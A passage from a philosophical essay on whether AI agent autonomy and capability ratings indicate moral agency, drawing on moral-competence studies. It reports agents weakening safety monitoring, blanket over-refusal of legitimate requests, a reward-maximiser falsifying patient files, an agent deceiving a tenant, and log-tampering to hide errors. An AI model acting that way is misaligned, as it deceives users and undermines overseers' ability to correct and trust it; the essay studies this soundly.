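| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Participants blamed the AI much more when it chose the method, but they did not blame it more when it also chose the goal. They may have been right to care about the method, since an agent that has to choose one has a chance to notice a moral reason against it. But an agent can choose theft without understanding that theft is wrong, and the experiment measures how people judge a fictional AI, not what real systems understand. When the researchers swapped the roles, participants tended to blame the human more than the AI for the same action, so they weren't judging by the action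 alone.

### Evidence from conduct

The best argument for considering these dimensions is that a system that never acts gives us little evidence of how it would act. The refund agent without tools can write that keeping an overpayment is dishonest, but we can't see whether it would give the money back until the administrator restores its tools.

Behaviour can also be more informative when it is unsupervised. A trainee who is honest while her supervisor watches may only be afraid of getting caught. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen and kill the king. A record of what an agent did when nobody was approving its steps could likewise be good evidence of which considerations affect its behaviour.

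However, that evidence would come from the record of what an agent did, not from its rating. Two coding agents could both be rated L4 even if one cancels a deletion when it discovers that the files are customer records and the other goes ahead.

A low score isn't evidence that moral agency is absent either. Doctors once dismissed a stroke patient's finger movement as a spasm, and tests didn't show that he was fully conscious and able to reason until four months after the stroke. *Locked Out* reports that others frequently underestimate the abilities of people with locked-in syndrome. When someone can do very little, we have less evidence of her abilities, and it's easy to assume that she has fewer of them.

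A high autonomy rating might still be weak evidence of moral agency if people gave more freedom to AI systems with better moral judgment, as hospitals do with doctors they trust. Suppose 60% of AI systems that were moral agents had high ratings, and 50% of other systems did. A high rating should then raise a 1% estimate that a system is a moral agent to about 1.2%. Even that increase may be too large, because the level of autonomy often depends more on the user than on the system. For example, experienced users of Claude Code turn on full auto-approve more often than new users.

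Claude Code's L4 rating means that it could delete the records without anyone's approval. The colleague can better use the rating as a reason to ask who allowed that and to read the log of what Claude Code did before it deleted them.

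## Goal complexity, planning, underspecification and generality as evidence of moral agency

How well an agent plans, interprets vague requests and handles unfamiliar work depends mostly on its model rather than its permissions. These abilities also resemble the mental capacities of a moral agent more than freedom from supervision does. The colleague therefore has a better case if he argues from goal complexity, long-term planning, underspecification and generality rather than from the L4 rating. As with autonomy, we can ask whether moral agency requires high scores, follows from them or grows with them.

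### Balancing goals and weighing reasons

An agent that balances several goals does something that resembles moral deliberation. Suppose a courier company's routing agent can send a van past a school at home time or the long way round. The school route saves six minutes, which the agent values at £2 each, or £12 in total. The agent puts the expected cost of possibly hitting a child at £15, so it chooses the long way. Semler's driver likewise counts a possible injury to a bystander against the quick route and takes a slower road.

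How deep the resemblance goes depends on where the £15 comes from. If it is what the company expects to pay in compensation, a better insurance policy might cut it to £5, and the agent would start sending vans past the school even though the children would be in as much danger as before. A driver who cared about them wouldn't change his route because his employer had new insurance.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count constraints as a source of complexity, so "achieve X without letting Y happen" is a more complex goal than X alone. But the grade doesn't depend on what Y is. "Free up disk space without deleting customer records" and "free up disk space without deleting any file whose name begins with Q" each have one constraint. Some constraints serve wrongdoing. An embezzler has to take the money, keep the accounts consistent and avoid the auditor's attention, while an honest treasurer only has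 to keep the accounts. Embezzlement is the more complex goal, but being able to manage it doesn't make anyone more of a moral agent.

We can test whether an agent holds a constraint for a moral reason by looking at cases that nobody listed. An agent that doesn't delete the records because customers rely on them should also avoid scrambling them or posting them online, and it should be willing to delete a customer's record when that customer asks. An agent that only has a rule against deletion might get all three cases wrong.

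A moral agent needs a little goal complexity. Acting intentionally involves pursuing some goal, so a system at GC.0 can't be even a minimal moral agent. But the requirement is low, since a seven-year-old can know that hitting is wrong long before she can plan anything complicated.

A high score isn't enough for moral agency either. Airline crew-scheduling software balances rest hours, qualifications and costs. It handles more competing requirements than a human scheduler could, but it has no concept of wrongdoing. Long-term planning is an even easier criterion to meet, because Chan and colleagues define it to include making predictions far ahead, which a climate model does.

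Planning affects how much a moral agent can take into account. Someone who can't think past next week can't consider that a leaking tank will contaminate a well next year, and can't sensibly promise to look after a friend's children in the summer. A better planner can consider more moral reasons, but this helps only if the planner treats them as reasons.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating goal complexity from the length of the tasks an agent can complete, measured by how long humans take. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), of the evaluation group METR, found that leading models had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take human experts around 50 minutes, and that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities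 of public models are still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and an agent could finish most of them without encountering a moral consideration.

### Agents that generate their own goals

At GC.5, the top grade, an agent generates its own goals without limit. The colleague might see this as the point where a tool becomes a moral agent, because a tool has only the purposes its owner gives it.

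This argument conflates two abilities that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished. One is the capacity for a conception of the good, roughly the ability to form, revise and pursue one's own idea of a worthwhile life. The other is the capacity for a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a machine without feelings could in principle have both, and would then be a person with rights against others.

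Even if they are right, GC.5 resembles at most the first ability. A collector might devote his life to rare stamps, later give them up for coins, and steal whatever he can't afford. He chooses and revises his own goals, but he shows no sense of justice. If he had never understood why theft is wrong, his ability to choose new goals would not give him that understanding. A hospital porter whose manager sets all his tasks may understand much better what he owes to other people.

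The colleague can make the more limited claim that some flexibility about goals is probably necessary for responsiveness to moral reasons. Acting on a moral reason often means taking up a new goal. A commuter whose only aim is to catch a train has to adopt another one when a stranger collapses on the platform. An agent that could never do this would be unable to respond to many moral reasons, unless its original goal was already broad enough to cover them. But the commuter doesn't need anything close to an unlimited ability to invent goals.

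Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think today's AI agents have neither of Rawls's capacities. When they call these systems self-directed, they mean only that the systems choose among actions, adjust their plans and keep going without continuous guidance. They also doubt that the two capacities will emerge as models improve, and expect that developers would have to build them in deliberately. If that is correct, an agent could reach the highest level of goal complexity without acquiring a sense of justice.

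### How an agent fills gaps in its instructions

Underspecification is more promising, because gaps in an instruction leave room for moral judgement. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, points out that instructions to AI agents will always be incomplete. Agents face too many kinds of situation for anyone to write a rule for each, so they have to interpret their instructions.

An agent's score for underspecification doesn't depend on which method it picks, as long as the method works. Suppose a property manager gives two agents the same instruction: "Get flat 12 empty by the end of the month so we can renovate." The tenant is a widow whose lease runs for another year.

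The first agent reads the lease, finds the tenant a similar flat nearby, offers to pay for the move and tells her that she is free to refuse. The second agent uses its access to the building's controls to turn off its tenant's heating every night, and sends her letters implying that she has broken the lease. Both flats are empty on the 30th. Nobody told either agent how to empty the flat, and neither needed help, so they get the same score. They could easily match on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality too.

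We learn much more from their methods than from the score. The second agent either didn't recognise that freezing and deceiving a widow counted against its plan, or recognised it and went ahead. The first agent's conduct is some evidence that the tenant's interests made a difference to it, though it may only have been worried about a lawsuit. We could test this by seeing whether it would still tell her that she could refuse if it learned that she couldn't afford a lawyer and would never otherwise find out her rights, and whether it would leave the heating on if the law changed to let landlords cut it off. An agent might fill one gap in its instructions well for many reasons, but if it did so repeatedly when kindness brought it no advantage, that would be hard to explain without some responsiveness to moral reasons.

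Real systems also fill gaps in ways their users didn't intend. Chan and colleagues note that an algorithm designed to predict people's interests may shift those interests instead, and they count this as an increase in its agency. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran a test similar to the example of the flat. In one of their three scenarios, a company asks a support agent to recommend an upgrade if it suits the customer. The customer is elderly and confused, and has already declined the upgrade because of its cost. The agent has to decide whether the upgrade "suits" her. Libert and colleagues didn't treat either answer as correct. They rewrote each scenario in five ways without changing any morally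 relevant fact, and ran each version 100 times at each level of stakes.

In tests of nine leading models, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points. People also respond to wording, and someone torn between two defensible options might choose either. But rephrasing the facts doesn't remove a reason to spare the customer, so a swing that large is good evidence that no such reason controlled the choice. However, this was the most extreme result, and each trial tested a single decision at the end of a scripted history.

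An agent's ability to complete long tasks doesn't establish how it handles gaps in its instructions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses self-contained, well-specified tasks to be fair to both humans and machines. This is sensible for measuring skill, but it removes most of the gaps that would require an agent to use moral judgement.

A moral agent must cope with underspecification to some extent, because moral requirements are themselves underspecified. "Don't take advantage of people", for example, doesn't list the ways of taking advantage of someone. A person who could apply it only to cases her parents had described would have memorised examples without understanding the principle. But being able to work out one's own method is not enough for moral agency, since a program that searches for a molecule to block a virus does that.

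A higher score can even go to the less conscientious agent. Suppose the programmer had asked Claude Code to free up disk space without mentioning customer records. An agent that stopped to ask about the records would score lower on underspecification than one that deleted them, because it needed more instruction, even though asking is often the conscientious way to fill a gap.

### Breadth of skill and breadth of moral understanding

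A person who thinks it's wrong to lie to patients but sees nothing wrong with lying to customers, friends or children seems to have learned only a hospital rule. Semler describes moral understanding as including drawing the right conclusion in similar cases, which turn up in every part of life. The colleague can therefore argue that a moral agent has to be general.

The generality in his argument differs somewhat from the generality the taxonomies grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale measures how many kinds of task a system performs well, whereas his argument concerns whether a concept carries over from one setting to another. A man with a severe learning disability may be unable to read, add up or cook, and still know that stealing is wrong at home, at work and on the bus.

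Human moral understanding is also patchy. Plenty of people are scrupulous about money but dishonest in love, and slaveholders could be considerate neighbours. We still regard them as moral agents, and blame them partly because they understood fairness in other parts of their lives. So a minimal moral agent must be able to carry some moral understanding from one case to another, but it doesn't need to understand every domain equally well.

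Moral agency does seem to require some breadth of knowledge. To see why it would be wrong to delay a patient's operation just to tidy a schedule, an agent has to know something about pain, fear, families and lost wages. A system that knew only how to fill slots in a calendar couldn't have the concept of harming someone. Generality is therefore more plausibly a requirement for moral agency than efficacy is, even if the necessary level is well below G.4.

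Skill at many tasks doesn't guarantee that moral judgement transfers. Libert and colleagues found that a model's success in one of their scenarios did not predict its success in another. Lazar and his collaborators wrote seven versions of a statement, each clearly more worth choosing than the one before, and checked whether models' preference for it over other statements rose accordingly. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for consistency, compared with 10% for a model not yet trained in how to behave. Consistency was lower on subjects further from what that training covered. Lazar suspects that the values a model learns in training may not extend to unfamiliar subjects, though he hasn't tested this yet.

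### AIXI as a limiting case

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an ideal of generality. AIXI could learn any pattern that a computer program can produce and would choose well in any environment that a program can describe. Nobody can build it, because no computer could carry out the calculation.

AIXI works roughly as follows. It considers every program *q* that would have produced all its observations so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 12-bit program has a weight of 1/4,096, a quarter as much. AIXI then works out the total reward *R* that each plan *a* would earn if *q* were the true description of the world, and picks the plan with the highest weighted sum:

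value of *a* = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *R*(*q*, *a*)

If AIXI ran a hospital and were rewarded for every patient whose file read "recovered", it would treat patients brilliantly when treatment was the surest way to get that word into the file, and alter the file when that was surer. It could predict that the patients' families would call altering the file fraud, and could anticipate every argument they would give, but those arguments would affect its choice only if they affected its reward.

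AIXI would behave impeccably if we gave it a reward that tracks what is right, but if someone later changed the reward, it would behave appallingly with the same skill and knowledge. Greater generality would only make it better at pursuing whichever reward it had. Perfect generality is therefore not sufficient for the capacity to act on moral reasons.

It is less clear that AIXI would fail Semler's test for a minimal moral agent, because she counts a psychopath who knows which acts are wrong as one. AIXI might have the concept of wrongness without regarding wrongness as a reason to do anything, just as a historian can have the concept of heresy, and predict exactly what an inquisitor would condemn, without regarding heresy as a reason to act. If AIXI's calculations amounted to beliefs and intentions, Semler might therefore have to count it as a minimal moral agent too. AIXI would not pass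 the stricter test, which requires moral concepts to affect what a system does, since moral concepts could affect AIXI only as information about its reward.

### General and moral competence in language models

The colleague can reply that Claude Code, unlike AIXI, is built on a model that learned by predicting human writing, and people constantly write about what they owe each other. Distinguishing a lie from a mistake helps in predicting how a quarrel in a novel will continue. Lazar thinks models clearly acquire some deep moral understanding this way. If so, general and moral competence might increase together in existing systems, even though a system could in principle have one without the other.

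Some evidence supports him. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave 75 model configurations thousands of dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare. The distance *D* between a model's preferences and the average human's fell as the model's size *S* grew (*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)). A tenfold increase in size therefore reduced the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take a model about 1,000 times larger.

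That is slow progress, and it's unclear whether it is moral. The dilemmas varied the victims' social status and physical fitness as well as their number, so a model would score higher by matching any preference people have for saving the rich or the athletic. The study shows that larger models are better at matching people's choices, but any good predictor of human behaviour would match them well.

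*MoReBench* (2025) seems to suggest the opposite. Experts in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas, and the researchers scored models' reasoning on half of the dilemmas. The scores barely correlated with the same models' results in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, or with their popularity among users (*r* between −0.245 and 0.216).

But the comparison covered only 14 models, most of them strong. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.7. Larger models may also have lost marks by writing out fewer of their steps. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared. So the study doesn't rule out a substantial link between general and moral competence.

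In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to do the philosophers' part of the same exercise by listing what a good analysis of each dilemma should consider. They compared the models' lists with the philosophers' lists, and compared those results with the models' scores for writing an analysis.

| Models | Share of the philosophers' points in the model's list | Score for the model's own analysis |
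| --- | --- | --- |
| Three leading models | 84–89% | 68–72% |
| Four much smaller models | 81–86% | 54–58% |

The small models knew nearly as many of the relevant considerations as the large ones, but were worse at putting them together. If this is right, models learn the considerations early and with little compute, while their skill at using them in an argument grows with general ability. The small models' high scores could also mean that the listing task is too easy to distinguish good moral reasoners from bad ones.

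Smaller models can also sound like good moral reasoners. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh et al., 2026) graded 13 models on a six-stage scale of moral development and found that size had only a small effect. The models had little room to score higher, since 86% of their answers were in the top two stages, which few human adults reach. Some models gave higher-stage justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage. This mismatch was smallest in the largest models with extra training in reasoning, which gives the colleague's view some support.

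Two other results are less favourable to him, though neither is strong. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) found that more capable models were better at resisting misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones. However, the nine models, mostly from 2024, got only about half of the two-option moral questions right before any pressure was applied, so they had little moral knowledge to lose. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still fell short of humans in METR's November tests at scoring philosophical arguments, which is only one part of moral reasoning.

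The evidence so far concerns what models recognise and say. Lazar separates the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and the disposition looks much less closely linked to general competence. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models to help users get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. Models often recognised why a rule had no force and refused to help anyway.

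Lazar reports that OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved obedience. xAI's Grok models made the opposite mistake and helped with many harmful requests. Claude and Google's Gemini distinguished the cases better. These are all very general systems, so differences in breadth of skill are unlikely to explain the pattern. Lazar attributes the blanket refusals to how companies train their models after the initial stage of learning from text. Training choices could therefore change how a model responds to moral reasons without changing its generality score.

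The generality score still gives the colleague some evidence about whether a system has a concept of wrongdoing. An agent at G.3 has to handle language as well as logic, so it has very probably been trained on human writing that includes moral concepts. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at G.1 and had no moral concepts in its training. But the colleague could learn as much by asking whether a system was built on a language model, and the score barely helps him distinguish a language model that would stop before deleting the records from one that wouldn't.

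## What the taxonomies leave out

To hold off on deleting records because a customer relies on them, an agent has to notice that this reliance matters and change its plan for that reason. None of the three main taxonomies grades agents on either ability. Some of their dimensions are close to capacities that moral agency requires, but four of those capacities have no real counterpart in the taxonomies.

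| Missing capacity | Closest dimensions | What a high score leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral concepts | Generality | Whether the system can tell cruelty from bad manners |
| Responsiveness to moral reasons | Adaptability, goal complexity | Whether it would change course for someone's sake when that doesn't serve its goal |
| Reflection on one's reasons | Long-term planning, GC.5 | Whether it can judge that a goal is a bad one and drop it |
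| Answering for one's conduct | None | Whether it can explain what it did, admit a wrong and make amends |

Semler also requires intentional action. Chan and colleagues' goal-directedness only partly matches this requirement, because a search engine can score well on goal-directedness without intending anything.

Someone who answers for an act treats it as her own, gives her reasons for it and accepts that they may have been bad ones. This takes some moral understanding, because she can't explain why an act was wrong unless she understands why. Leaving a record of the act isn't enough, since a flight recorder helps investigators explain a crash without answering for it.

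### Why a risk assessor can do without them

Risk assessors have sensible reasons for omitting these capacities. Reflection is hard to observe. An agent can write a paragraph of reasons for deleting a file, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that researchers have found a model's written reasoning doesn't always cause its actions. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a moral concept, and a regulator who tested for one would have to decide which moral distinctions count. Most rules don't need the software to be able to answer for its conduct, because a regulator can fine the company regardless.

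Many safeguards also work on agents that don't respond to moral reasons. If the programmer had blocked Claude Code from deleting anything in the customer database, the records would have survived no matter how little the agent cared about the customer.

*Black Box Deployed* applies this reasoning even to systems that make moral decisions. It proposes ten criteria for them, which it illustrates with a language model that drives a public bus. Some of the criteria, such as "moral imagination", sound demanding. But the paper argues that people can use these systems without first establishing that they have genuine moral understanding, as long as the systems reliably behave much as a human moral agent would.

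It is difficult to know whether a model will behave well in new situations. Suppose two pharmacists get full marks in an exam, one because she understands why certain drugs are dangerous together and the other because he memorised the answers. They are equally safe until a new drug arrives that his memorised answers don't cover. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, 2026) makes a similar point, arguing that evidence of moral competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale.

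A risk assessor can ignore an agent's moral capacities when deciding which files it may access. Those capacities matter more if the agent will allocate organs for transplant, because it will face cases that nobody tested.

### Self-regulation by norms

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, wrote *Agency in Humans and AI* to explain what agency is and how it relates to intelligence. Their working paper, updated in July 2026, describes seven basic capacities. An agent represents its surroundings and its options, has goals, estimates what each option is worth, chooses between them, plans and monitors itself, learns when results differ from what it expected, and does all this more or less independently. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty has several of these capacities to a small degree.

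This list overlaps heavily with the governance taxonomies. But Chai and Railton add that more sophisticated agency involves further capacities, including self-reflection, working out what others think and want, and self-regulation in light of norms.

Self-regulation is different from obedience. Chai and Railton point out that at age three or four, children in many cultures start to resist adults' requests that they think are harmful or unfair. A child who did whatever any adult told her would not be safe, because some adults are mistaken or malicious. Chai and Railton think AI agents will likewise need some independent judgement. Fixed rules won't be enough, because applying even a simple principle such as "don't deceive people" takes skills that people acquire through practice.

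Risk is therefore as much a concern in Chai and Railton's work as in the governance taxonomies. But a governance taxonomy helps people decide how much outside control an agent needs, while Chai and Railton also ask what would enable the agent to control itself.

They are less convincing about why an AI agent would care about norms. They argue that any agent with goals needs freedom, security and resources, so it benefits from a society in which nobody coerces or deceives anyone else. This gives an agent a reason to keep the rules only for as long as it benefits. They expect agents to cooperate to stop any one of them from becoming dominant, and that might keep the peace. But a burglar who stays at home because his neighbours are watching the street isn't acting on a moral reason. An agent could be very good at regulating itself by norms and still act only for its own advantage.

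Chai and Railton also think the law could hold AI agents accountable much as it does corporations, which have no unified mind or moral emotions. A court might restrict an agent's resources or freedom of action, and the agent could learn from the setback. This would be useful, but an agent can learn from a setback without answering for its conduct, as a dog does when it stops stealing food after a scolding.

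### Tests of moral competence

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. This distinction resembles the one between the two pharmacists. The roadmap describes three problems in testing a language model for moral competence.

The facsimile problem is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. Language models' training data includes most of the dilemmas that philosophers and psychologists use, and centuries of commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar dilemma is weak evidence of understanding. Haas and colleagues want testers to invent cases that no model has seen and to ask the same question in several formats. They cite research in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether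 they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

Moral multidimensionality means that many features of a situation can affect what is right. UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Tuesday makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the model's answer.

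The problem of pluralism is that moral norms differ between cultures, so there may be no single set of correct answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgements of real dilemmas with people's. The models matched people when people largely agreed, but when people disagreed, the models did not reflect the range of opinion and drew on a narrower set of values.

This matters a great deal to a company that sells one model in every country, but much less to the colleague. A farmer who knows only her own village's customs, and has one firm opinion about each, is still a moral agent.

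Joshua May, a philosopher who helped write the roadmap, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current AI systems have moral competence, though future ones might. Most existing tests can't show whether a system has it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe that evaluations have focused mainly on whether models reach the same judgements as humans.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) examined five skills instead: identifying the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when more information is needed. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's summary, models matched or outperformed humans when the relevant features were obvious, but did worse when they weren't.

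That is a bad pattern for a coding agent. It sees a folder called something like "backup_old_2" and has to work out that the contents matter to someone, because nobody tells it that a customer depends on those records.

Using one model to mark another's moral answers raises a further difficulty, because the marker must already be morally competent. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when testers change details that shouldn't matter, so nobody has to decide which list of features is correct. However, a model could pass by overlooking the same thing every time.

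### A test with actions

Libert and colleagues, whose scenario about a confused elderly customer appeared in the discussion of underspecification, tested what models do, not what they notice or how they reason. In another of their scenarios, an agent monitors a factory where a chemical leak is developing. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval, so it must either enter the code anyway or wait.

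Since neither choice counts as correct in this basic version, Libert and colleagues ask whether the model's choices meet four conditions:

- Verdict stability means that rewording the scenario doesn't change the choice.
- Monotonicity means that as the stakes rise, from a contained leak to one that would poison a nature reserve and a school, the model may switch from one choice to the other but not back again.
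- Decisiveness means that the model doesn't choose as if by tossing a coin.
- Pareto viability means that when everyone involved prefers one option and the rules allow it, the model takes that option.

To measure stability, they take the variance in how often the model acts across five wordings and subtract the variance expected from chance, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/100 for an average rate *p* and 100 runs per wording. Suppose a model enters the code in 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% of runs. The average is 50% and the variance is 0.125. Chance accounts for only 0.0025 of that, so nearly all the variation would come from the wording.

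Each of the nine models was run 3,500 times in each of three scenarios, and none was coherent across all three. Libert and colleagues also found that changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's outputs are, could shift how often the model broke a rule by up to 48 percentage points. A developer can change the temperature without retraining the model, so moral competence, as this experiment measures it, depends partly on how a model is deployed, as autonomy does.

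Passing the test would not show much, because a simple program with no concept of harm could pass it. The program would enter the code if a manager had approved it and otherwise wait. In the basic version it always waits, whatever the wording and however bad the leak, so it is stable, monotonic and decisive. In one of the special versions a manager gives permission, and the program acts. In the other there is no longer any need to act, and it waits. It therefore meets all four conditions. Libert and colleagues accept that their conditions are minimum requirements for good behaviour, not a definition of it.

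Failing is more informative, because a choice that swings with the wording probably isn't under the control of any moral reason.

### Competence without moral personhood

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are more impressed by current models, which they find already have "considerable normative competence", meaning the ability to form judgements and limit one's actions in light of many kinds of moral norm. The best models can explain the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate exam, pick out what matters in unfamiliar cases, and follow long documents about the character and values their makers want. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that models do some of this more consistently across different framings than typical people do.

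That last claim is hard to reconcile with the chemical leak experiment, but the experiment doesn't contradict it outright. Libert and colleagues had no human comparison, since nobody can wipe a person's memory and repeat the same scenario thousands of times. They also tested decisions under time pressure, whereas a model that writes an essay about a dilemma can mention every consideration without having to act on any. Still, if normative competence includes limiting one's actions, the decisions are better evidence of it than the essays.

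Howells-Whitaker and Lazar nevertheless deny that current systems have a sense of justice, which requires an agent to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. Rawls contrasted citizens who are committed to fair rules with those who obey only until they are strong enough to break them.

Since we can't observe commitment directly, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest looking for robustness, which means keeping to the principles even when abandoning them would benefit the system. A tester could put a system in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others, to see whether it defends the same rules in both positions. Testers can repeat this far more often than they could with a person. They may also be able to look inside the network to check whether the principle is affecting the decision. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system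 might realise it is in a test and behave better than usual.

Robustness is a good test of responsiveness to moral reasons, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar accept too many ways of producing it. One is a monitor that intercepts forbidden actions before the system carries them out. A man whose car won't start when he has been drinking never drives it drunk, however much he wants to, but that doesn't show that he cares about other people on the road. Even if we counted the monitor as part of the AI agent, it would matter whether the monitor weighed moral considerations or only matched actions against a list.

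### Commitments and ownership

Suppose the programmer opens a new session the morning after the deletion. Claude Code reads the log, apologises and promises never to delete customer records again. Keshet would say that nobody has apologised or promised. In his view, an agent can be responsible only if it takes its actions as its own and its mental states mean something to it.

Keshet contrasts a thermometer with a person who thinks she sees a dog in a yard. Her thought is about the dog, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer showing 22°C in a freezing room is broken rather than mistaken, and its reading is about temperature only because people use it that way. He thinks a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading.

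Keshet also rejects the idea that a model makes a choice just because it could have produced a different output. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or part of a word, and software then picks one, often with some randomness. Keshet is right that randomness doesn't make an action anyone's own. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to keep a promise is no more the author of the result than someone who deliberates.

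However, a description of the mechanism can't show by itself that nothing in the system responds to reasons. A description of a brain as cells that fire with certain probabilities would leave out promises and apologies, even though people make them. Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes models as learning to predict human text and generating text only afterwards. Companies also use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. This doesn't give a model commitments, but it does mean that more than imitation of text has shaped its behaviour.

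Keshet's most useful example is a model that asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises, justifies breaking them in another, and can't reconcile the two. The complaint is fair, and testers could check whether a given system has this problem. But a system that did reconcile them wouldn't satisfy him. He holds that good behaviour can never be enough, because even a system that functions just like a person might have no meaning or ownership of its own.

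### Values that came from someone else

Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They think a bacterium has it because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive. In their view, an AI system can't learn from experience as it goes, and it pursues objectives that its designers fixed.

The claim about learning is out of date. A coding agent runs a program, reads the error message and tries something else. Chai and Railton report that most modern agents already have components for planning, memory and continual adaptation. The claim about fixed objectives seems to rule out the bacterium too, since it didn't choose to value survival.

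Formosa and colleagues have a better argument about full autonomy, in the philosophers' sense of governing oneself. Such autonomy requires an agent to examine and revise its values. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under oppression, because training imposes values that the system can't critically revise.

If the comparison is right, it counts against self-government but not obviously against moral agency. A woman raised to believe she must always defer to her husband may not be fully self-governing, but she can still do wrong by cheating a neighbour, and she may know that it is wrong.

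Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system without consciousness might have a limited kind of moral agency. It would need to identify and weigh moral considerations across a rich variety of new cases. A toaster that switched on a warning light when it got hot wouldn't qualify, even if it really deliberated about its duty to warn people, because it could only make toast and work the light. They suggest that engineers might build a system that qualifies by combining explicit ethical principles with learning from examples, though they admit that the result might only look like deliberation.

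A stricter condition is reflexive autonomy, the ability to evaluate and revise one's initial programming and to act on one's own reasons. This condition explains why freedom from supervision isn't enough. A naval gun that finds and fires at missiles by itself lacks reflexive autonomy because its aims are still those of its engineers. The condition is a reasonable requirement for a fully responsible agent if it means being able to conclude that something one has always valued is wrong and start to live differently. People can do this, although they can't rewrite their own brains. If the condition meant literally editing one's own code, an agent that rewrote itself to finish its tasks faster would meet it without any moral reflection.

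### What a new dimension could settle

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could add a fifth scale, for responsiveness to moral reasons. At level 0, no morally relevant fact would change what the agent did. At level 5, morally relevant facts would change its decisions in the right direction, and irrelevant facts would not change them, across every kind of task, including unfamiliar ones where acting well required a sacrifice. Testers would grade the agent on its actions in realistic work, using many rewordings of each case.

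This scale could settle several factual disputes. It would show whether the competence that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see in models' moral reasoning carries over to agents' actions, and it could show whether an agent copes with the variety of new cases that Formosa and colleagues have in mind. Researchers could also use it to check whether agents that score higher for generality or goal complexity are more responsive to moral reasons, which is the correlation the colleague needs.

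Whether any score is high enough to show moral agency depends on what moral agency is. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar might take a sustained score of 5 as good evidence that a system acts from moral principles. Keshet would reply that the system still owned none of its decisions. People who think moral agency requires feeling, or that values imposed by engineers can never be a machine's own, would also be unconvinced. These disagreements are about how to interpret perfect behaviour, so more data about behaviour won't resolve them.

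A low score would be less disputed. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, Keshet, and Formosa and colleagues would all deny that an agent at level 0 could be responsible. It could still be a minimal moral agent by Semler's more lenient test, which a psychopath with moral concepts can pass. The scale would therefore be more useful for ruling out responsible agency than for establishing it.

### Readiness to accept correction

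A taxonomy might also add a scale for corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction. *Black Box Deployed* includes it among its ten criteria. Corrigibility is useful because mistakes do less harm if people can stop an agent and change what it does. It also looks like a moral quality, since a decent person listens when someone says she is hurting them.

Suppose a supervisor tells two coding agents to stop a deletion because the files are customer records, and both stop. Later he tells them to alter the log so the customer never finds out what went wrong. One agent alters the log and the other refuses. A test that counted how often an agent followed instructions would give a higher score to the agent that altered the log. Yet the conduct of the agent that refused is better evidence of responsiveness to moral reasons, just as a four-year-old shows some moral sense when she won't help an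 adult be cruel.

A regulator could still reasonably prefer the first agent. An agent that refuses orders it thinks are wrong will sometimes refuse by mistake, and nobody can yet check an AI system's moral judgement well enough to know how often. Chai and Railton would answer that total obedience is safe only if the person giving the orders can be trusted, and in this example he can't be.

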